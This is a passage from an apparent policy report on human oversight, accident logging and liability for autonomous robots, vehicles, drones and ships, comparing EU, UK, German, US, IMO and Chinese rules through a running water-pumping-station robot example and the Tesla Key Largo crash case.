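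Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mostly makes companies responsible. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the carmaker or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. If someone in the car is expected to take over, that person is the user-in-charge and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose the immunity if they ignore a proper request to take over. This is close to the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the nearest human is protected and investigations focus on the company. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

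Since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine by itself, but it gives the department a record of violations it might otherwise not have learned of.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) proposed Part 108 would move primary responsibility for drone flights from individual pilots to the operating organisation, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The rule would allow routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight at up to 400 feet, including infrastructure surveys. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft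 and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) reports that a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. Without a coordinator, a drone could fly with nobody watching, provided the manufacturer had persuaded the FAA that this was safe. The operations supervisor, who doesn't fly drones, would then be the only individual accountable for the flight.

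Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, as of 3 December, the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the final version since 10 July.

Shipping regulators have kept the ship's traditional commander, the master, in charge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. Under the code, a human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, whatever its mode of operation. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment.

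The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (US Coast Guard, 2026) and has been in effect as a voluntary instrument since 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the planned date for a binding version. Several national delegations thought that date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

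In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics, but the framework is mainly a plan for standards that others will write, and it does not put anyone in charge of a particular robot. China's rules for robotaxis are more specific. The transport ministry's trial guideline of December 2023 allows a fully autonomous taxi to run without a safety operator in the car if a remote operator oversees it and the city government agrees.

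If an autonomous ship hits a pier, one master was in charge, but that master may have had no more chance to prevent the collision than the pumping-station supervisor had to save the joint. IMO addresses part of the problem by advising companies not to give remote operators any duty they can't carry out safely and effectively from the remote centre. This closely resembles the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. It is unclear how far this advice would protect a master ashore, whose responsibility never lapses, and IMO's safety committee decided that separate rules on delegating the master's tasks were not yet needed.

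Part 108 has the opposite weakness. It spares the person at the screen from being responsible for a company's whole drone operation, but it makes it easier for staff to assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. The best model for a pumping station seems to be Germany's, which gives a qualified individual specific duties and requires the company to make sure they are carried out.

### The pumping station under EU law

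The AI Act's high-risk areas include the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, road traffic, and critical digital infrastructure, but the listing covers only AI used as a safety component in running them. One of the Act's recitals gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system now serves a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A robot that photographs gauges to save staff a walk would probably fall outside the definition, but the pumping-station robot is probably covered because it can close a valve against a running pump and injure someone. Suppliers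 usually make the first assessment, and they have an incentive to describe a robot as a convenience.

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

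Orrick adds that a system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. A water company that bought robots in November 2027 could therefore run them for years without meeting the oversight duties, while a company that bought a new model in January 2028 would have to meet them. An update that let the older robots turn a new kind of valve might count as a substantial modification, but a new battery presumably would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, which may affect a publicly owned water company.

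The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also covers robots. The Omnibus moved this regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where fewer of the Act's obligations apply. The Machinery Regulation will therefore matter more than Article 14 of the AI Act for a robot that is high-risk only because it could run into someone. The pumping-station robot may fall under both laws, the Machinery Regulation because it moves by itself and the AI Act because it works in a water supply. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to clarify how the AI Act fits with laws of this kind.

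### What the person must be able to do

The AI Act and the IMO code list similar abilities for human overseers. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The IMO code calls for crews and remote operators to be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and take over. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that its oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. The lock on the pumping-station robot's arm is one such limit.

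Both lists describe abilities without specifying how good they must be. For example, two inspectors could disagree about whether a supervisor who notices half of all abnormal behaviour meets the requirement to notice it.

The Machinery Regulation is more specific about autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns them of dangers that require intervention. The supervisor may use it only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see its working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must not be able to run when this function is off.

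An inspector can test the last requirement in a minute by switching off the supervisor's console and trying to start the robot. The limit on commands is harder to apply at the pumping station. In the earlier valve example, the supervisor tried to prevent the burst by reopening the valve from the control room. Reopening it might count as moving the robot to a safe state, or as an ordinary working command that the supervisory function should not allow. Before selling the robot, the maker would have to settle this with whoever assesses it.

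Part 108 also restricts what the person can do. The FAA rules out designs that rely on a stick, throttle or joystick, according to a passage quoted by DroneXL. A flight coordinator could use buttons or a touchscreen for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading, and the drone's software would do the flying. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected that this effectively excludes traditional piloting.

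Bainbridge's work on lost skills supports the FAA's choice, and one person can't fly ten drones with ten joysticks. But if the software is at fault, a command to change heading still goes through it. The IMO addresses this by asking for an override that is simple to use, independent of the system it controls, and able to give the person control immediately. A robot's emergency stop should be independent in the same way.

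IMO also expects people to always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". The experiments on vigilance and takeover suggest that no one can guarantee this after six uneventful hours. Under the code, companies should design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but the code does not specify how a company would show that its duties do so.

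Guidance written for infrastructure is more cautious about AI. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps. The agencies want people to remain responsible for functional safety and to keep making the decisions that matter most for it. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems and recommend ways to send data out of a control network without giving the AI access to it.

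The guidance is voluntary, and its advice on networks suits software better than robots. A one-way data link would prevent an AI model from sending commands to the pumping station's controllers, but a robot could still walk up to a valve and turn it. The water company therefore has to treat the robot's arm as another connection to its control system and decide what the arm is allowed to do.

### How quickly they must be able to do it

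Article 14 of the AI Act contains no time limit. The only number it gives is for certain biometric identifications, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. IMO asks for "ample time" to understand the situation and assume responsibility, and for software that lets people take over quickly enough to minimise risk. In Germany, the vehicle must alert its technical supervisor with sufficient time in reserve. None of these would give the pumping station's manager a figure for "in time", and Sharma and Pursiainen did not give one either.

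UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's attention. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop. An inspector can check this wait with a stopwatch. Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest.

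Regulators more readily set deadlines for responding after a machine has caused trouble than for intervening beforehand. California, for example, requires companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and Shanghai requires them to reach an immobilised test car within 15 minutes. These tasks are much the same for every company, so one limit can suit all of them. But the time available to stop a closing valve depends on the pipe, the pump and the age of the joints, so no legislator could know it in advance.

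Another option is to limit the number of machines per person. China's robotaxi guideline requires at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. If a hundred cars stopped at once, as in Wuhan, at least 34 operators would be available. By the fan-out formula, one operator can handle three cars if each car works alone for twice as long as it then needs attention. Modern robotaxis presumably need much less help than that, so on an ordinary day the rule makes companies pay for operators with little to do. The spare operators are useful only when many cars need help at once, but a company may need them badly then, as San Francisco's blackout showed.

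The FAA has not set a ratio of drones to flight coordinators. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), the FAA's proposal would bar a coordinator from managing more drones than they can handle safely. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. The proposal would also limit the size of some fleets. For example, a basic permit for package delivery would cover up to 100 drones, but that limit does not determine how many people must watch them.

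The IMO's approach is similar to the FAA's. Each ship run from a remote centre needs its own document setting the minimum crew, and a centre with several ships also needs an approved plan for dividing the watches. If a centre has approval for one ship, adding a second may require the authorities to review the assumptions behind that approval. This is a good rule for the water company to copy. It could treat a ninth robot as a change to the supervisor's job and test that change before the robot starts work.

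Regulators seem to find it easier to set numerical limits on where a drone flies than on how much attention a person pays to it. Part 108 would relax some requirements for drones within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, where crewed aircraft are not expected to fly. DroneXL reports that these drones would not need equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft, though their operators would need the infrastructure owner's permission. Anyone with a map and a drone's flight record can check whether it stayed within 50 feet, but can't use them to check whether its coordinator was paying attention.

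### What happens if nobody can step in

German law has the clearest rules for the vehicle itself. If it loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. It must also refuse any manoeuvre from the technical supervisor that would endanger someone, and stop safely instead. Many of the cars in Wuhan failed to do what the first rule requires, and the second rule covers a mistake like the one in Austin. An inspector can test both rules on a closed track by cutting the link and sending an unsafe manoeuvre, and a law can keep cars that fail off the road.

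IMO says a ship that leaves its approved operating conditions should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested beforehand, and that does not create an intolerable risk. If it can't do this, or the fallback fails, the crew or remote centre should follow a contingency plan. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback. Designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. A remote centre should treat an abnormal situation involving more than one ship as an alarm. This advice is also sound for any fleet that depends on one server.

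The code also says that if attackers break into a remote centre, a separate mechanism should be able to cut its link to the ship. The ship should then stay in a fallback state until a secure centre or somebody on board can take control. The pumping station has no such arrangement so far. Its robots accept commands whenever the radio link is working, so an intruder in the control room could approve any valve on the list. The arm lock would still block a valve while its pump was running.

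The AI Act provides less guidance on what a machine should do when its overseer is absent or too slow, and relies more on penalties for companies. A provider or deployer that neglects its oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives a large company a strong reason to appoint an overseer, but a weaker reason to find out whether the overseer can do the job, because the Act doesn't define effective oversight.

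### Terms and tests

The following table sets the vaguest important term in each rule beside something an inspector could check.

| Rule | Left to judgement | An inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether people can oversee the system "effectively" | That the deployer has assigned an overseer and the stop control works |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Whether the supervisor has a complete and accurate view | That the machine cannot run with its supervisory function off |
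| German road law | Whether the supervisor had sufficient time | Where the vehicle stops after losing its link |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether the car is as safe as a careful and competent driver | That an authorised entity answers for the car |
| California's rules | Whether a blocked car was properly directed to leave | That staff answer emergency services within 30 seconds |
| FAA Part 108 (proposed) | How many drones one coordinator can handle safely | Working hours and recent experience |
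| IMO code | Whether the master had ample time | That one master is responsible at each moment |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Which decisions need a person | Whether data can flow back into the control network |
| China's robotaxi guideline | Whether remote operation is safe in the chosen area | That each remote operator has at most three vehicles |

None of these rules sets a maximum time for a person to recognise a danger and prevent the harm. Their numerical requirements are mostly indirect measures of good supervision. Part 108 would limit operations staff to a 14-hour duty day and a 50-hour week, and require flight coordinators to have five hours' experience with the same model of drone in the previous 12 months. These requirements are easy to check and probably help. But a coordinator in the thirteenth hour of a shift would still be within the duty-day limit, although Mackworth's volunteers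 were already missing more signals after half an hour.

The German and Machinery Regulation tests are useful even though they give yes-or-no answers instead of numbers, because both show what the machine does when human control is lost. By contrast, an inspector can confirm that a water company has assigned an overseer under the AI Act without learning what the machine would do if that person lost control.

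### Why regulators leave room

IMO explains in the code that it wanted rules that set goals, favour no particular technology and avoid accidental barriers to new uses of autonomy. Few autonomous ships are in service, so a figure chosen now would rest on very little evidence. IMO therefore plans to collect experience before it writes the binding version. Some members of its safety committee argued that the 2030 target for adopting that version should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

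The US Department of Transportation describes Part 108 as performance-based, meaning it sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. Nilsson sees this as letting companies adopt new technology and adapt to different needs. A fixed limit of five drones per coordinator might be unsafe over a city with today's software but needlessly strict over farmland with better software.

This problem is hardest for the AI Act, because Article 14 covers systems as different as software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a waterworks. The article requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Those standards were not ready, and Orrick says that difficulties with them helped cause the delay to December 2027. It adds that the Commission must now request standards that cover both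 the AI Act and the laws for particular products. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that laws and policies set broad boundaries but rarely give operational detail, and that standards are often more precise.

These are good reasons not to set a single number in law, but they don't justify having no numbers at all. A regulator could require each company to write down, for every serious hazard, how much time a person has to respond and how much they need, and then test the company against those figures. The law would stay flexible, and two inspectors using the same document could reach the same verdict.

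IMO's approval process comes fairly close to this. The company describes how the ship will operate and assesses the risks, then agrees the criteria for judging the ship with the country where it is registered. Setting the criteria jointly is a weakness because ship registries compete for business, and a country that asked for a demanding takeover test could lose the ship to one that didn't. Publishing the figures would let others, including the ports these ships visit, see such differences.

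### When people cannot do the overseeing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green concludes that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the people overseeing them.

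The criticism is worth taking seriously because Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. A company could warn its supervisors about the bias, record the warning, and argue that it had complied. If a supervisor then approved the wrong valve, the record would make that person look careless.

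Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that advise officials, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official who overrules a score may not learn for years, if ever, whether the decision was right. But a company can test a robot's stop button 299 times and see each time whether the robot stops. Green's argument is therefore weak against a stop button but strong against the tasks that come before anyone presses it, such as noticing that a routine request is wrong.

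Green wants institutions to take on more of the responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. Green does not propose removing the duty of oversight, and removing it would not help the technician beside the pipe.

At the pumping station, this would reverse the usual order of events. Before its first robot turned a valve, the water company would have to give the regulator the results of testing its supervisors with fake requests, including how many they wrongly approved late in a night shift.

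## Records, investigations, liability and insurance after an accident

Suppose the regulator accepts the water company's test results, and one night the robot still closes the wrong valve and a burst joint injures the technician. The technician, the regulator, the insurers and all four firms want to know what happened, but most of the evidence is on computers belonging to firms that may have to pay.

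### What a log needs to record

The investigator has to reconstruct events that took less than half a minute. A station camera can show the water hitting the technician, but not whether the robot requested permission or when the supervisor's command arrived. The log would need entries like these, which are invented and use the times from the earlier valve example:

| Entry | That night | What it helps to establish |
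|---|---|---|
| Oversight mode | Supervising, with no approval needed for this valve | Whether a person had to agree first |
| Sensor summary | Water on the floor, "leak" at 91% confidence, image attached | What the software responded to |
| Requests and replies | No request; supervisor orders "reopen" after 21 seconds | Whether the supervisor could have prevented the burst |
| Commands and movements | Close valve at 02:14:07; valve shut at 02:14:11 | Whether the arm did what the software ordered |
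| Versions | Model 4.2; integrator last changed the valve list in March | Who gave the robot access to the valve |
| Delays | Alarm took one second to reach the control room | Whether the link contributed |

The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the pump started at 02:14:00 and the arm moved seven seconds later. If the robot's clock was ten seconds slow, its log would put the closure at 02:13:57, before the pump started, and suspicion would shift to whoever started the pump.

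### A black box for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft open standard. The recorder stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

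The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which could save an injured bystander a long search. Each operational record must contain the time and a check on the record's integrity, but camera images, motor commands, instructions and decisions are all optional. A maker could therefore comply with the draft and still record little about an accident beyond the time. The draft has no standard entry for the oversight mode, although makers can add their own.

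The integrity check is also too weak for a dispute between firms. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. It detects accidental damage, but anyone who altered the record could calculate a new code to match. The water company could address this by sending a copy of the log to an outside body every few minutes.

When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). A day of data would cover the night of the accident but not the integrator's decision in March. Changes to software and permissions take very little space, so the company could keep a separate record of them for as long as it owns the robot.

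*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers played warehouse staff, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton that helps with lifting. In the scenario, the wearer scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, a box drops on the wearer's face while he is working alone. Two investigators who had not watched the performance interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 readings a second.

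At the moment of the second accident, every reading fell to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. For the scuffle, the data showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague. The investigators could not be confident of this, because a real fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. A single staged accident proves little about how often recorders help, but nobody noticed this fault in time to fix it, which shows why a recorder needs to raise an alarm when one of its inputs fails.

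### Recorders and logs that the law requires

Cars can carry two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. For cars that drive themselves in lane, UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a record of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. This small record can settle whether the person or the machine was supposed to be driving. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

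Germany's Road Traffic Act most closely matches the table above. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store 13 kinds of data, including the software version, the delay on the radio link, any commands from outside and the times when someone approved an alternative manoeuvre. A water company could record most of the same data for its robots.

The EU's AI Act is less specific, listing minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like those on oversight, now start in December 2027 for infrastructure.

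Six months of video is much harder to store than six months of text. A robot that writes 200 bytes of text a second produces about 3 gigabytes in six months. If it also saves a 100-kilobyte image every second, the images add about 1.6 terabytes, or nearly 13 terabytes for the station's eight robots. The company could keep the text for the whole period and save images only from the minutes around a valve movement, an alarm or a human command.

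Keeping fewer images would also protect the staff, whom the robots film all day. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed the black box's contents, time window and privacy as matters for research, and privacy is still a problem. If a log is detailed enough to clear a supervisor of blame, a manager can also use it to count the supervisor's pauses. The company could promise to open the detailed log only after an incident, and record who opens it.

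### When the defendant has the data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked away to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car immediately sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him data and told him it was corrupted. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.

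In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes on a copy of the chip's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the victims' side had spent recovering it.

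The victims' lawyers nearly went to trial without the snapshot. They recovered it because the police had kept the computers for five years and because they could afford an expert. Tesla had suggested switching on the unit to see what it held, but the lawyers refused. Their expert said this could have started an update and put the data at risk. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

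Chinese courts have the same difficulty. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), points out that companies hold the operating logs and core technical data, so injured people struggle to prove fault or causation. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that lets people ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain. This helps only if the data still exists when the court asks for it.

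### What happened and why

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* suggests that recording a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the design the paper discusses, in which a separate component handles the ethical reasoning, but much less so for a large neural network, whose internal states are many numbers that are hard to interpret. A complete log might show that the network labelled an image of condensation as a leak without showing which feature of the image led to the error. A written explanation from the model doesn't solve the problem, because it can be sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

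If the log contains the original image and identifies the exact software version, investigators can rerun the same model and change one thing at a time. If the model no longer outputs "leak" when they edit a lamp's reflection on the wet floor out of the image, they have found a cause they can act on, even if they can't explain the network as a whole. The model supplier must have kept the old version for this to work, so the water company should require that in its contract.

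### Reporting an incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the national authority. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. At the pumping station, this rule would stop the model supplier from installing a corrected model the next morning and wiping the old one.

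The categories are harder to apply than the deadlines. It is unclear whether a broken wrist counts as serious harm to a person's health. If a town loses its water for a day, the disruption is serious but hardly irreversible, so the two-day deadline might not apply, even though many people would call the accident an infrastructure failure.

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report that its car had passed the school bus in Austin. A similar rule for robots would miss every wrongly closed valve that hurt nobody, even though such errors can alert a company to a problem before it causes harm.

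Records of robot accidents are generally poor. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues searched a US government list of industrial accidents since 1984 and found 43 that mentioned a robot, 29 of them fatal. It is unlikely that two-thirds of all robot accidents are fatal, so the list must leave out many less serious ones. Airline and hospital staff, by contrast, investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses every year.

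### Inquiries that do not assign blame

Aviation accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They keep this work separate from assigning blame, and rules restrict how the information they collect can be used, so that pilots and engineers can speak openly. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues want robot accidents investigated the same way, and illustrate the method with an invented accident.

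An elderly woman falls at home, and her care robot fails to call for help. Investigators identify the causes of each event by asking whether it would still have happened without them. They find that all four ways the robot might have learned of the fall failed. The robot was too far away to hear her, a cleaner's disinfectant had probably damaged its sensors, its wireless link to the home's own sensors had dropped out, and she was not wearing her alarm bracelet. The link mattered most, because without it the robot could not have raised the alarm even if it had detected the fall. The investigators recommend a backup connection and ask the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot.

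An inquiry into the cleaner's fault would have examined whether she followed instructions, and she had. An investigation into causes at the pumping station would look beyond the supervisor to the missing pump check, the valve list and the old joint, each of which could be fixed.

An injured technician may want to know who wronged them and who will pay. If the inquiry keeps everything it learns confidential, they have to establish the facts again from scratch. American law offers a workable compromise. Lawyers may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about probable cause in a claim for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators establish. An inquiry into a robot accident could likewise release the logs to everyone and protect what people said in interviews.

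Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame, but few countries have anything comparable for robots off the road. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues doubt that Britain's workplace safety regulator has the expertise to investigate robot accidents, and propose a team led by independent experts that also includes a manager from the site and a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer. The team needs the engineer's knowledge, but at the pumping station each of the four firms would want to be represented. The firms could supply data and correct technical errors while the independent members write the conclusions.

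### Ways to claim compensation

The technician may have several ways to get compensation, which differ mainly in what they have to prove.

| Basis for the claim | What the technician must show | Who might pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A firm was careless, and this caused the injury | Any of the four firms | Proving carelessness from the firm's own records |
| Product liability | The robot or its software was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Maker, model supplier, perhaps the integrator | A sound robot that someone used badly |
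| Strict liability of the operating company | The robot caused the injury | Water company | Few laws impose it for robots off the road |
| Workers' compensation | The injury happened at work | Employer's insurer or a public fund | Covers only workers, and often only part of the loss |

A well-known test of negligence comes from a 1947 American case about a drifting barge. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

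B < P × L

Suppose an arm lock that reads the pump's status costs €3,000 over the robot's life, and a burst would cost €400,000. If the chance of a burst without the lock was 2%, the expected loss is €8,000, so leaving out the lock was careless. If the chance was only 0.5%, the expected loss is €2,000 and leaving it out was reasonable. The case then depends on the estimated probability of a burst, and the firms hold the test results that would support an estimate.

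Strict liability avoids this argument, since the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. German law, for example, makes a road vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes. Product liability in Europe is also strict, so even a careful manufacturer can be liable, but the claimant still has to show that the product was defective.

### The new Product Liability Directive

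The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces rules on defective products from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers AI systems, as News.at's *Humanoide Roboter zwischen AI Act, DSGVO und Haftung* (2026) notes, and treats software as a product whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. The pumping station's model supplier could therefore be liable alongside the robot's maker. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

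Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still update a robot in its fifth year therefore remains liable for defects those updates introduce. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as its manufacturer, and this could include the integrator. When courts decide whether a product was safe enough, they may also consider its ability to keep learning.

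Under the directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the technician presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply with the order, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the technician needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

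A company in Tesla's position in the Key Largo case would thus have risked a presumption of defect if it failed to produce the snapshot. The rule gives firms a reason to keep good logs, though it is less clear how a court will treat a firm whose robot never recorded the data.

The directive does not cover much of the loss that an infrastructure failure can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It covers the technician's injured wrist, but not damage to the water company's pipes, a factory's lost production or the inconvenience to a household without water. It also does not make the water company liable merely for running the robot, so a claim against the company would depend on national law, usually negligence.

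A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made such claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone injured by a robot in the EU may now find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the company that deployed it.

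### Dividing fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who then took Tesla to trial in Miami. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

News reports give two totals for the verdict, $329 million and $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the total at $329 million, made up of $129 million in compensation for the whole loss and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla was ordered to pay $243 million, which is the punitive damages plus its 33% share of the compensation, about $43 million. McGee's share would be about $86 million, far more than most drivers could afford. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims bear the risk that the other party can't pay. Under the new EU directive, someone injured by two liable manufacturers can collect the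 full amount from either.

The victims' side argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that these features were not customary in 2019, that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from inventing safety features.

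The point about the accelerator is strong, but the one about custom is weaker, because Cadillac had been selling a system that used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways since 2017. That year, the NTSB also recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

The recovered snapshot supports arguments on both sides. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it would have reached them in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Drivers in the takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average, so a warning issued then would probably have come too late. This weakens the claim that a warning would have saved the people, but strengthens the case for keeping Autopilot off that road. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. That is also plausible, because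 an attentive driver would not have had to wait for the car to detect anything.

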